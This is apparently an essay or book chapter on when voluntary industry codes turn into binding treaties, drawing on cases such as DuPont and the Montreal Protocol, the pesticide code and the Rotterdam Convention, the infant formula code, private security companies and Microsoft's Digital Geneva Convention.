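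In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members had improved. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American plants report the toxic chemicals they release. Congress had created the register in 1986, largely because of Bhopal. King and Lenox followed more than 3,000 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted each plant's releases by toxicity, and compared the result with the releases they would expect from a plant of that size in the same part of the industry. They could then compare the members' rate of improvement with that of companies outside the programme.

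The companies that joined tended to be large and well known, and dirtier than others in their sectors. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox attribute this to the programme's lack of explicit sanctions, which let companies benefit from its reputation without doing the work.

The study's comparison is limited because companies chose whether to join the programme, so members and non-members may have differed in ways the data do not capture. The study also measures routine pollution, not accidents, and a plant can cut its daily emissions without reducing the risk of a catastrophic leak, or the reverse. It is good evidence against claims that the programme reduced its members' routine pollution, but weak evidence about whether the programme made another Bhopal less likely.

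### Why did so many deaths produce so little treaty law?

Governments responded to Bhopal with national laws. India passed a broad environmental protection act in 1986, and the American law that created the toxics register also required companies to help local authorities plan for chemical emergencies. The main international result was the International Labour Organization's (ILO) Prevention of Major Industrial Accidents Convention of 1993. It requires employers to identify hazardous installations and report on their safety, and governments to inspect them. It entered into force in January 1997 after only two ratifications, the usual minimum for ILO conventions. About twenty states have joined since.

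| | *Titanic* | Chernobyl | Bhopal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry commitments beforehand | Agreed routes, which the ship followed | Peer review of American plants, not Soviet ones | No Responsible Care programme yet |
| First treaty afterwards | SOLAS, 1914 | Notification and assistance conventions, 1986 | Labour convention, 1993 |
| Time from disaster to text | 21 months | 5 months | 8½ years |
| Text ready in advance | Partly: the routes, and earlier conference work | Yes: IAEA guidelines | No global text |
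| Harm across borders | Yes: passengers of many nations on the high seas | Yes: fallout over much of Europe | No, though the parent company was foreign |

Part of the explanation is who was harmed. The *Titanic*'s dead included rich and prominent Britons and Americans, whose governments already dominated Atlantic shipping. Chernobyl's fallout landed on states with seats at the IAEA and experts who could draft a treaty. Most of Bhopal's victims were poor residents of one Indian city. India could change its own law, but it had much less power to make the big chemical companies' home countries accept new duties. India sued Union Carbide in New York, but a judge sent the case to India's courts in 1986, and India settled for $470 million in 1989.

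The gas also stayed in India. Other governments could regard the leak as a failure of Indian regulation, or of one company, and fix their own plants without a treaty. Governments can respond differently when the damage crosses a border. In November 1986, a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel killed nobody, but the water used to fight it washed pesticides into the Rhine, which carried them through France, West Germany and the Netherlands. In 1992 European governments adopted a convention on industrial accidents whose effects cross borders. About forty parties have joined, roughly twice as many as have joined the labour convention.

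Whether a disaster crosses borders cannot be the whole explanation, because the International Labour Organization (ILO) has persuaded most countries to ratify other conventions on domestic matters, such as child labour. The lack of a ready text probably mattered too. The European Community had adopted a directive on major chemical hazards in 1982, after an accident at Seveso in Italy, but nobody had prepared a global equivalent. The ILO published a code of practice on major accidents only in 1991, and the convention followed two years later, when Bhopal was no longer in the news.

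These three disasters cannot show which condition matters most, because Bhopal lacked nearly all the advantages the other two had. Sandoz helps separate the effect of cross-border damage from that of the death toll, but it is only one case, in a region where governments were used to making rules together. India ratified the labour convention in 2008, more than 23 years after the Bhopal leak, and the United States, where Union Carbide had its headquarters, has not ratified it.

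## When do companies want binding rules?

Companies usually resist binding rules, but some have asked for them. British shipowners did so in the early 1920s, to bind their foreign competitors. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals blamed for damaging the ozone layer, called for an international limit on them. The pesticide industry came to accept binding rules on its exports in the 1990s, after opposing even a voluntary version. Competition between companies explains much of this.

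### Two boiler makers

Suppose that Brandt, the boiler maker in the fictional country of Arden, has one rival, Osterman in Belmark, and that no law yet requires relief valves. Fitting valves costs a firm $10 million a year. When either firm fits them, it prevents explosions that would scare customers away from every make of boiler, which is worth $8 million a year to each firm. If only one firm fits valves, it has to charge more and loses $15 million a year in sales to the other.

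If both firms fit valves, each ends up with 8 + 8 − 10 = 6. If only Brandt fits them, it ends up with 8 − 10 − 15 = −17, while Osterman gets 8 + 15 = 23.

| | Osterman fits valves | Osterman does not |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt fits valves | Brandt 6, Osterman 6 | Brandt −17, Osterman 23 |
| Brandt does not | Brandt 23, Osterman −17 | Brandt 0, Osterman 0 |

Brandt does better without valves whatever Osterman does. It gets 23 instead of 6 if Osterman fits them, and 0 instead of −17 if Osterman doesn't. Osterman is in the same position, so neither firm fits valves and both get 0, although both would get 6 if they both fitted them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises doesn't solve it, because each firm would gain 17 by breaking its promise. The firms need a law that binds them both, under which a firm that breaks the law can expect to lose more than 17. If inspectors catch only half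 of the violations, the fine has to be more than 34.

A firm would fit valves voluntarily if they were worth more to it than 25, the combined cost of the equipment and the lost sales. Load on top was probably easier for oil companies that owned their cargo to adopt voluntarily, since the recovered oil was worth money and few customers would have left because of it.

Now suppose that Arden passes its Boiler Act and Belmark does nothing. Brandt has to fit valves and gets −17. A treaty that also bound Osterman would raise this to 6, a gain of 23. Repealing the act would only return Brandt to 0, but repeal may be easier to obtain than a treaty, and some British shipowners campaigned for it in the 1930s. Osterman would lose 17 under the treaty, so it has good reason to oppose it.

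A third boiler maker, in Corvia, could undermine the treaty from outside. If its cheaper boilers take sales from Brandt and Osterman, each firm's payoff is 6 minus its loss from those sales. Once that loss exceeds 6, both firms would be better off with no rule and would stop supporting the treaty. A firm that cannot escape its home law would accept a larger loss, because its alternative is −17 or worse. The treaty's members could protect both firms by refusing to import boilers from Corvia.

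Real companies don't know these figures in advance. They can also change some of them by lobbying or inventing a better product, and DuPont did both.

### DuPont's pledge and the aerosol ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol sprays and foam, and for cleaning electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont then had more than half of US CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the company's strategy.

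DuPont officials pledged to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". The pledge did not define credible research and left DuPont to judge when the condition was met. Meanwhile, the company asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better science. It warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 people.

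In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. The United States did not end the use of CFCs in aerosols until 1978, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. European governments rejected the American approach, so producers such as Britain's ICI kept selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the global market because of the ban. The ban also left them with spare capacity, and their prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade.

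DuPont was now in much the same position as Brandt after the Boiler Act, but it did not ask for a treaty. It had little reason to seek limits abroad while it could still hope to avoid further limits at home. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to extend the limits beyond aerosols, DuPont helped found a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. In the early 1980s new scientific reports lowered the expected loss of ozone to between 2% and 4%, the Reagan administration showed little interest in further rules, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

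### Why DuPont changed its position in 1986

That hope faded for several reasons. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA in 1984 for failing to act on its 1980 proposal, and the settlement gave the agency deadlines for deciding whether to regulate. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, far larger than anyone had predicted. CFC production was also growing again, as sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam made up for those lost in aerosols.

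In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began reviewing the evidence. They found that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. EPA officials were already saying in public that only an immediate cut of 85% would stop chlorine from accumulating. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, Steed and the director of the Alliance believed that strict regulation in the United States was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

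DuPont announced its new position that September, after waiting for the Alliance to announce its own. It still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger, but accepted that scientists could not identify a safe rate of growth and that limiting emissions worldwide would be prudent. It supported a protocol to the 1985 ozone convention, arguing that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective", partly because of "significant trade and economic equity questions". It also wanted any further US regulation to be consistent with international agreements.

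The statement was unusually frank about substitutes. DuPont had published findings on several in 1980, but neither the market nor regulation had given anyone a reason to produce them commercially. DuPont estimated that, with the right incentives, manufacturers could introduce substitutes in volume within about five years. The EPA and environmental groups could now use the industry's own estimate to argue for a phase-out.

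European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and wanted to exploit it. They reluctantly accepted limits on world production, but only at levels that allowed some growth. Their position was close to Osterman's, since they had kept the aerosol business that American companies had lost. Maxwell and Briscoe add that DuPont supported the treaty only after US officials assured it that the treaty would not give European producers a competitive advantage.

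### The Montreal Protocol and the countries outside it

States adopted the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* on 16 September 1987. Each party had to hold its consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. Parties that produced CFCs had to limit production on the same timetable, with small allowances. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay all these steps by ten years.

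The negotiators also had to deal with producers in countries that stayed out, like the boiler maker in Corvia. One safeguard was that the Protocol could not take effect until at least eleven parties, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. This prevented a few countries with strict policies from being bound while most of the market remained free. The parties met this condition in time for the Protocol to enter into force on 1 January 1989.

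Article 4 restricted trade with states that did not join:

- Within one year of entry into force, parties had to ban imports of CFCs and the other controlled substances from non-parties.
- Within three years, they had to draw up a list of products that contained these substances, such as refrigerators. Parties that did not object to the list then had a year to ban imports of those products from non-parties.
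- Within five years, they had to decide whether they could also ban or restrict products made with the substances but not containing them, such as electronics.
- From 1993 developing-country parties could not export controlled substances to non-parties. Other parties could, but they could no longer subtract those exports when they calculated their own consumption, so each ton sold to an outsider used up part of the seller's allowance.

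A non-party could be exempted from the import bans if it supplied data showing that it fully complied with the limits and the parties agreed that it did. The restrictions therefore targeted countries that avoided the limits rather than every country that hadn't signed. The parties later tightened these restrictions. The amended text in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 4* bans exports of the original substances to any non-party from 1993, with no exception for industrialised countries.

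These rules protected DuPont in the markets of member countries and gave a government that wanted to export refrigerators a reason to join. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified, which is very rare for a treaty, but the trade restrictions were not the only reason. Developing countries had argued that rich countries caused the problem, since rich countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs. In 1990 the rich countries agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. The fund and the trade restrictions both made membership more attractive, and the number of ratifications doesn't show how much each contributed.

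Concern about outsiders also affected the timing of US regulation. A government that has already imposed limits at home has less to offer other countries in a negotiation. When the EPA proposed national rules to carry out the Protocol, its head, Lee Thomas, said that if the US imposed the limits independently, other nations might decide they need not join, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*.

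The Protocol also has a faster way to tighten its limits than the tacit acceptance procedure for safety at sea. If the parties cannot reach consensus on deeper cuts to a substance the Protocol already controls, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' consumption can decide. Unlike a SOLAS amendment, the decision binds even parties that object, and a state can avoid it only by leaving the Protocol.

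### Science, substitutes and profit

DuPont's support had limits even after governments agreed on the treaty. At the signing, a company spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that the treaty's cutbacks were unnecessary because there was "no imminent hazard" (*46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*). When three US senators wrote in February 1988 to remind the company of its old pledge, DuPont still maintained that the evidence did not justify ending production.

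In March a panel of scientists that included McFarland reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Less than a week later, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs, but gave no timetable. Company officials denied that the senators' letter had influenced them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. One of them later testified that nobody had discussed the financial consequences that week. In a later account to Congress, DuPont described the phase-out as voluntary and based on scientific consensus, and pointed out that it came more than two years before governments agreed to one.

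That account has the dates right but is probably too generous about DuPont's motives. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had effectively chosen substitutes in 1986, and that the 1988 announcement only accelerated the change. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with poor margins. Few rivals could make the substitutes, because they required sophisticated engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment. DuPont expected to sell them for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs. Customers would not pay that while CFCs were available, and only governments could take CFCs off the market. Smith (1998), analyzing the company's ethics, likewise concludes that it put shareholders first.

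Profit alone doesn't explain the timing, however. In 1980 DuPont fought the EPA's proposal, even though it already knew of several substitutes and CFCs were a poor business. The main changes by 1986 were that the ozone hole had been discovered, production was growing again and American regulation was much more likely. Scientific evidence, and public alarm about it, made continued inaction unlikely. DuPont wanted an international rule instead of a stricter American one because it feared losing more sales to Europe. Substitutes then made a phase-out possible and gave the largest producers something to gain from it.

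Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary. A single case cannot prove this, but the failure of the EPA's 1980 proposal is reasonable evidence that substitutes and poor profits alone were not enough.

DuPont's expected profits were also uncertain. The electronics industry switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned production so that circuit boards needed no cleaning, and DuPont lost its most profitable remaining CFC business as a result. A company that helps to create a binding regime also cannot control what governments do with it afterwards. Congress taxed the gains that producers made from scarcer CFCs. It also limited hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes that damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do. DuPont had hoped to meet up to 40% of future demand with them. The treaty later limited HCFCs too, and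 UNEP's text of Article 4 bans trade in them with non-parties from 2004.

DuPont changed its position but did not adopt a private code. The industry had no agreed text on CFCs that governments could have turned into law. DuPont's 1970s pledge contained no limits, dates or procedures, and governments wrote those into the Protocol themselves. The case is good evidence of when companies will support a treaty, but it offers little evidence of how a voluntary standard becomes one.

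### A voluntary code for pesticides

The pesticide code did become partly binding, although an intergovernmental body wrote it. By the early 1980s many governments worried that companies were exporting pesticides banned in their home countries to countries that had no system for controlling them. In October 1982 a government consultation asked the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the United Nations agency for farming and food, to draft a code of conduct. The Bhopal disaster made the subject more urgent two years later. According to the records of an FAO conference debate, the drafting took more than three years and involved governments, environmental groups and the pesticide industry.

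FAO's member states adopted the International Code of Conduct on the Distribution and Use of Pesticides on 28 November 1985. It set voluntary standards for governments and companies on testing, labelling, packaging, advertising and other subjects. The final text omitted prior informed consent, which an earlier draft had included. Under this principle, a hazardous chemical should not enter a country unless its government knows about the risks and agrees to the import. According to the FAO conference report, a majority of members expressed "deep concern" about the omission, but they accepted the code to avoid delay and urged FAO to consider the principle in the first revision.

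The code's introduction argued against leaving the decision to exporting countries. Pests and climates differ, so a government in northern Europe cannot judge whether a tropical country needs a particular pesticide. This is a fair objection to an export ban, but a much weaker one to prior informed consent, which gives the importing government the information to make the decision itself.

Colombia, the Philippines, Venezuela and Zambia later proposed an amendment to add the principle, and in 1989 FAO and UNEP introduced a voluntary procedure. They added it to both the pesticide code and UNEP's 1987 London Guidelines, a similar text on trade in chemicals. A joint expert group selected 27 chemicals for the procedure: 17 pesticides, five especially hazardous pesticide formulations and five industrial chemicals.

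### What did the pesticide companies want?

The companies' trade association, GIFAP, represented more than 1,000 companies with about 90% of world sales. Geach (1988) managed public affairs in Asia and the Pacific for the pesticide business of ICI, which also competed with DuPont in CFCs. In *Agrochemicals*, he wrote that leading companies regarded the code as "mandatory in practice", and described checklists, training courses for dealers and reviews of labels. ICI required each of its national selling companies to report on its activities under every article of the code.

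Those reports went to ICI's headquarters, so they are not independent evidence that the company followed the code. Geach was also open that one motive was to avoid unnecessary restrictions on pesticides, which he argued would require industry, governments and farmers to implement the code together. *Crop Protection in the Developing World*, a paper from the code's first decade that is sympathetic to the industry, credits companies with better marketing and training. But it reports that pesticide control still varied widely around the world, and that governments and others had done little to support the code, often because they lacked resources.

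The industry had opposed prior informed consent even as part of a voluntary code, while the Pesticide Action Network, an alliance of campaign groups, pressed for it. In the early 1990s the companies began to support it. Congress was debating a bill in 1991 and 1992 to ban US exports of certain pesticides, and the industry feared such bans more than prior informed consent.

The two-firm example helps explain why. An American export ban would have bound only companies that exported from the United States, while European competitors kept selling to the same customers. A consent procedure could apply to all exporters and still let them sell to any government that agreed. But DuPont hoped to gain a new market from its treaty, whereas the pesticide companies seem mainly to have been choosing the less costly of two restrictions.

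### How prior informed consent works

At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments called for a legally binding version of the procedure by 2000. FAO and UNEP convened the negotiations, which ran from March 1996 to March 1998. States adopted the Rotterdam Convention on 10 September 1998. It works in five steps, which the Rotterdam Convention's *Overview* and an FAO guide for officials describe:

1. At least one country in each of two regions bans or severely restricts a chemical for health or environmental reasons and notifies the secretariat. A developing country can also propose a pesticide formulation that is causing harm under local conditions.
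2. A committee of government experts reviews the evidence, and the parties decide whether to list the chemical.
3. The secretariat sends every party a document that explains the risks, the reasons for the bans and possible alternatives.
4. Each government has nine months to respond. It can allow imports, refuse them, allow them on conditions or give an interim answer.
5. The secretariat circulates the answers every six months, and exporting countries must make their companies respect them.

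Suppose the parties to the Convention list a weedkiller that Arden makes, and Belmark refuses to import it. Arden must stop its manufacturers from shipping it to Belmark. Belmark must also stop its own factories from making it for domestic use, and refuse imports from every other country, including those outside the Convention. No local company or foreign rival can therefore legally take the sale from Arden's exporters. If Belmark allows the weedkiller, trade continues, because listing a chemical does not ban it.

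### What the voluntary years taught, and what became compulsory

After years of voluntary operation, the negotiators had a procedure that already broadly worked. They kept its list of 27 chemicals and agreed to run the revised procedure voluntarily until the Convention entered into force on 24 February 2004, after 50 ratifications. According to the Rotterdam Convention secretariat's history of the negotiations, more than 170 countries appointed officials to operate the procedure during those five and a half years, and experts identified another 15 chemicals. Governments could learn what the treaty would require of their ministries before they ratified it.

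Krueger (2000), in *Information in International Environmental Governance*, compared the 1989 procedure with the one agreed in 1998. He found that the later version made information exchange clearer and more transparent, and that the information mattered most to countries that could not otherwise get it. Because he published this more than three years before the Convention became binding, the improvements he found must have come mainly from better rules rather than legal force. He looked at the flow of information, such as how many governments replied, because the effect on poisonings was too hard to measure.

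Legal force mattered more when an importer refused a chemical. Under the voluntary procedure, an exporting country could ignore the refusal without breaking a treaty, whereas the Convention obliges it to make its exporters comply with it. Parties must also tell each other about their national bans. If a country exports a chemical that it has banned or severely restricted at home but that the Convention does not list, it must notify the importing country before the first shipment each year. The Convention also made labels and safety information compulsory for these exports and for listed chemicals.

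Most of the FAO code stayed voluntary, including its advertising standards and the training and product stewardship that Geach described. The Convention turned the part that governments could administer at the border into binding law.

Adding chemicals to the Convention's list has been difficult because the parties must agree by consensus. Since 2006, several governments have repeatedly used this rule to keep chrysotile asbestos off the list, although it causes cancer. The Convention had 165 parties when Boston University published *The Effectiveness of Global Chemicals Treaties*, an article about Henrik Selin's research on the Convention's record. Selin was responding to a study that documented legal and illegal exports of listed chemicals.

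## Why do many voluntary codes never become treaties?

Most of the pesticide code never became binding, and many other codes have stayed entirely voluntary. Some were meant to be voluntary, as the shipowners wanted theirs to be in 1921. For others, companies or governments wanted a treaty but could not get key states to agree.

### How voluntary rules can head off a law

People who would benefit from a law have to learn about the problem, organise and lobby before a legislature will act, which takes time and money. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled an industry that takes advantage of this by improving its conduct enough that the extra benefit of a law is no longer worth campaigning for.

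Suppose a strict law on factory emissions would be worth $100 million to the people who live nearby, and a successful campaign for it would cost them $30 million. If the factories do nothing, the residents campaign and end up $70 million better off. If the factories voluntarily make cuts worth $71 million to the residents, the law would add only $29 million, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the residents don't campaign. They end up $1 million better off than if they had, and the factories avoid the last and probably most expensive cuts. Maxwell and colleagues work out when self-regulation leaves nobody worse off, counting the cost of influencing policy.

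In the model, companies also do more when the threat of a law grows. If campaigning cost the residents only $10 million, the factories would have to offer cuts worth more than $90 million. Maxwell and colleagues tested this on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat. They found that a greater threat led companies to reduce their releases. However, conservation groups can also shame or boycott a company directly, so the result doesn't prove that the companies' main motive was to avoid a law.

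Unlike the residents in the example, real voters often don't know exactly what companies have done. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Participants were asked how strongly they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then asked again after reading about a voluntary programme. Fairly modest programmes reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, especially when every company in the industry took part.

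In simulations that Malhotra (2019) describes, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases if companies did nothing. That figure fell to 4% if all the companies made a demanding commitment and to 16% if they all made a weak one. An industry could apparently get most of the political benefit of promising 70% recycled content by promising only 30%. These results come from survey questions about environmental rules, and a real campaign group might examine companies' promises more closely. Still, they help explain the appeal of a broad but undemanding programme like Responsible Care.

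The opposing view is that voluntary codes prepare the way for law. Companies and officials learn what works, which makes a later law easier to write and harder to dismiss as impractical. Abbott and Snidal argue that softer rules are easier to agree on and help states deal with uncertainty. The prior informed consent procedure, which was voluntary before it became binding, fits this view well. Company action can also increase public support for a law. Other experiments found this effect for practices such as cage-free egg production, although it depended on people's politics.

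A voluntary code can both delay regulation and shape it. Load on top probably delayed equipment rules for tankers, but it also supplied the content of the 1969 discharge limits. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, another theoretical model, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. These models concern a regulator that can bind companies once it decides to act. A treaty also needs the consent of many governments, so it can fail even when the industry wants it.

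### Infant formula

In the 1970s, campaigners accused Nestlé and other manufacturers of persuading mothers in poor countries to give up breastfeeding. Companies advertised formula widely, gave free samples to new mothers and sent saleswomen dressed as nurses into maternity wards. A mother who used the samples for a few weeks could stop producing milk. If she could not afford enough formula, she might over-dilute it, and if she had no clean water, the mixture could make her baby dangerously ill.

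The World Health Assembly is the annual meeting of member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency. In 1974 it urged governments to review how companies promoted baby foods and to introduce advertising codes and laws where necessary, according to *International Code*, published by IBFAN, a network of groups that campaign for breastfeeding.

The manufacturers responded in 1975, when Nestlé and several competitors formed the International Council of Infant Food Industries and published a code of ethics. The code acknowledged that breast milk was best, but it let companies keep employing the "nurses", and no outside body enforced it. The companies may have hoped to pre-empt stronger rules, but they did not succeed for long. American campaigners launched a boycott of Nestlé in 1977. In October 1979, participants at a joint meeting on infant feeding held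 by WHO and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, agreed by consensus to recommend an international code. The Assembly endorsed the recommendation in May 1980 and asked WHO's director-general to prepare the text, according to the drafting history WHO (2020) printed with the code.

WHO can make binding rules more easily than most international bodies. Its constitution allows the Assembly to adopt regulations on certain subjects, including the advertising and labelling of medicines and similar products in international trade. Recommendations are not binding, but a regulation binds every member that does not reject it in time, much like an amendment to the safety-at-sea convention.

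Alive & Thrive's *After decades of advocacy the Code provided new tools to protect breastfeeding* reports that the United States and other industrialised countries pushed for a recommendation, arguing that a unanimous vote for one would produce a strong resolution. It relies on a handbook by Ellen Sokol, a supporter of the code. In January 1981 WHO's Executive Board unanimously proposed this weaker form. The Assembly adopted the code on 21 May by 118 votes to 1, with three abstentions, according to Baby Friendly Hospital Initiative Hong Kong Association's *International Code of Marketing of Breastmilk Substitutes*.

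The United States cast the only vote against. Like the manufacturers, the Reagan administration objected to the restrictions on advertising. Two senior US aid officials resigned in protest at the vote. Supporters of a binding code had given up the stronger legal form but still did not get a unanimous vote.

Under the code, companies should not advertise formula to the public, give samples to mothers or promote their products in hospitals. Nestlé promised in 1984 to follow it in developing countries, and campaigners suspended their boycott. They resumed it in 1988 because they thought the company was breaking its promise.

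National laws gave the code more force. The Assembly had called it a "minimum requirement" that every member should implement, and India banned infant formula advertising in 1992. Akarinohon's *International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, gives an undated count of 84 countries with laws that implement the code. The United States has no such law.

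In 2026 the code is still a recommendation, although later Assemblies have clarified and extended it. The lack of a treaty matters less for formula than it did for CFCs. A national ban on samples covers every company that sells formula in the country, so local manufacturers don't lose sales at home to foreign rivals with looser rules. The ban also protects mothers there whatever neighbouring countries do. But cross-border online advertising is harder for one government to control.

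### Private security companies

On 16 September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square while protecting a US diplomatic convoy. Iraq could not prosecute them because the American-led occupation authority had given foreign contractors immunity. A US jury convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

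Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross began talks on private military and security companies in 2006. In September 2008, 17 states, including the United States, Britain, China and Iraq, agreed on the Montreux Document. The first part restates the existing legal duties of states that hire these companies, host their operations or have them based on their territory. The second part recommends good practices, such as licensing companies and vetting their guards. The states said in the preface that the document was not legally binding.

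The companies then wrote a code for themselves, the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, which 58 of them signed in November 2010. They promised to vet and train their guards, limit the guards' use of force, and report serious abuses. In 2013 companies, governments and human rights groups founded the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) to oversee the code. ICoCA certifies companies, monitors their work, handles complaints and can suspend or expel a member. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the security companies delegated far more than infant formula manufacturers did in 1975.

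Some customers have given private security companies a reason to join the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) by requiring membership in their contracts. Switzerland went further and required companies that provide security abroad from its territory to sign the code. But a company that doesn't want customers that require membership can ignore ICoCA. Russia's Wagner Group, which fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, had little reason to seek certification because it worked for governments that did not ask for it.

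A group of UN experts on mercenaries drafted a treaty. In October 2010 the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, set up a working group of governments to consider it. The United States, Britain and other Western members voted against creating the group, while most African, Asian and Latin American members voted in favour. The council's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental working group* shows that the group's mandate included "the option of elaborating a legally binding instrument".

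That group did not produce a treaty, and the Council replaced it in 2017. By 2020 the new group's mandate was to develop a regulatory framework "without prejudging the nature thereof" (UN Human Rights Council, 2022). This wording probably made it easier for opponents of a treaty to take part, but it also let governments negotiate for years without deciding whether the result would bind them.

According to ICoCA (2025), the Council renewed the mandate in 2020 and 2023, and governments discussed a revised fourth draft in April 2025. By the seventh session, they had moved on to a revised fifth draft. Privacy International's *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies* calls for the right to privacy to be included throughout that draft, because these companies increasingly use surveillance technology. Geneva Academy's *New working paper identifies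 regulatory gaps in UN draft instrument* summarises a critique by Nikoloz Mosidze, who finds gaps in the fifth draft's treatment of the spread of weapons.

Pre-emption explains only part of this. The companies signed their code five weeks after the Council's vote, and Western governments could cite it and the Montreux Document as reasons a treaty was unnecessary. But drafting of the code had begun in 2009, and ICoCA now attends the UN talks in support of the states negotiating there. The governments that opposed a treaty also had their own reasons to do so, because many of the largest companies were based in their countries and they were among the companies' main customers.

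### Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention

Microsoft wanted a treaty from the start. In February 2017 its president, Brad Smith, called for a Digital Geneva Convention to protect civilians from government cyberattacks in peacetime. *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (Microsoft, 2017) proposed that governments promise not to attack the private sector or critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and not to steal intellectual property by hacking. They would also have to report software flaws to the manufacturer instead of keeping them for later use. An independent organisation, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would investigate attacks and publish evidence of which state was responsible. Technology companies would promise to defend all customers and not to help any government attack them.

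In a chapter of Broeders and van den Berg's *Governing Cyberspace* (2020), Robert Gorwa and Anton Peez suggest, as one possible reading, that Microsoft was partly trying to recover its customers' trust. In 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden had revealed that Microsoft was the first partner in PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which it joined in 2007. Microsoft also sold software to governments and companies all over the world, so even without the revelations it had a commercial reason to want fewer attacks on that software.

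The US government rejected Microsoft's call for a "Digital Geneva Convention" within weeks. Christopher Painter, the State Department's cybersecurity coordinator, said "It misses the mark" and argued that a treaty would limit American options for building partnerships against cyberattacks (Weber, 2017, *State Dept.'s top cyber official rejects call for 'Digital Geneva Convention'*). A cyber defence centre linked to NATO, the Western military alliance, also rejected the proposal (Inside Cybersecurity, *NATO cyber group rejects Microsoft's call for 'Digital Geneva Convention'*).

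Governments would have had to give up much more under Smith's proposal than under the Geneva Convention of 1864, which let armies protect hospitals while keeping all their weapons. Intelligence agencies keep some software flaws secret so they can use them to break into foreign computers. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals by exploiting a flaw that the NSA had known about and used. Smith's rule would have required the agency to tell Microsoft as soon as it found the flaw, which would have made the hospitals safer but deprived the agency of a useful tool.

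Russia was the most persistent state sponsor of a treaty on cyberattacks, though not the one Microsoft proposed, and the other main powers did not trust it. Russia had raised the subject at the United Nations in 1998 and sought a ban on information weapons. Western governments argued that existing international law already applied to computer networks and that a special treaty was unnecessary. They also feared that Russia and China would use such a treaty to justify state control of online content.

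Instead of negotiating a treaty, governments set up a series of UN expert groups. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. These include not damaging other states' critical infrastructure in peacetime and reporting software flaws responsibly. That December hackers cut off power to part of Ukraine, and no government publicly called the attack a violation of the infrastructure norm. In 2017 the NotPetya attack, which Western governments attributed to Russia, caused around $10 billion in damage. Broeders and van den Berg report that even then no state was willing to call it a breach of international law.

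Many of the eleven UN cyber norms restate existing legal duties, so their voluntary status is only part of the problem. Governments find it hard to prove who carried out an attack, and they may not want a rule that also limits their own operations. They were more willing to limit what others do. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a binding convention against cybercrime, which covers offences such as hacking and online fraud but places no comparable limits on states' own cyber operations.

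### What the companies could promise by themselves

In April 2018, Microsoft and other companies founded the Cybersecurity Tech Accord without waiting for governments to act. War on the Rocks describes it as partly a response to officials who had asked why Microsoft's earlier proposals covered only the conduct of states, and to other critics who asked why only Microsoft was making them. The 34 founding companies promised to protect customers everywhere, help developers and users improve their security, share information about threats, and refuse to help governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises".

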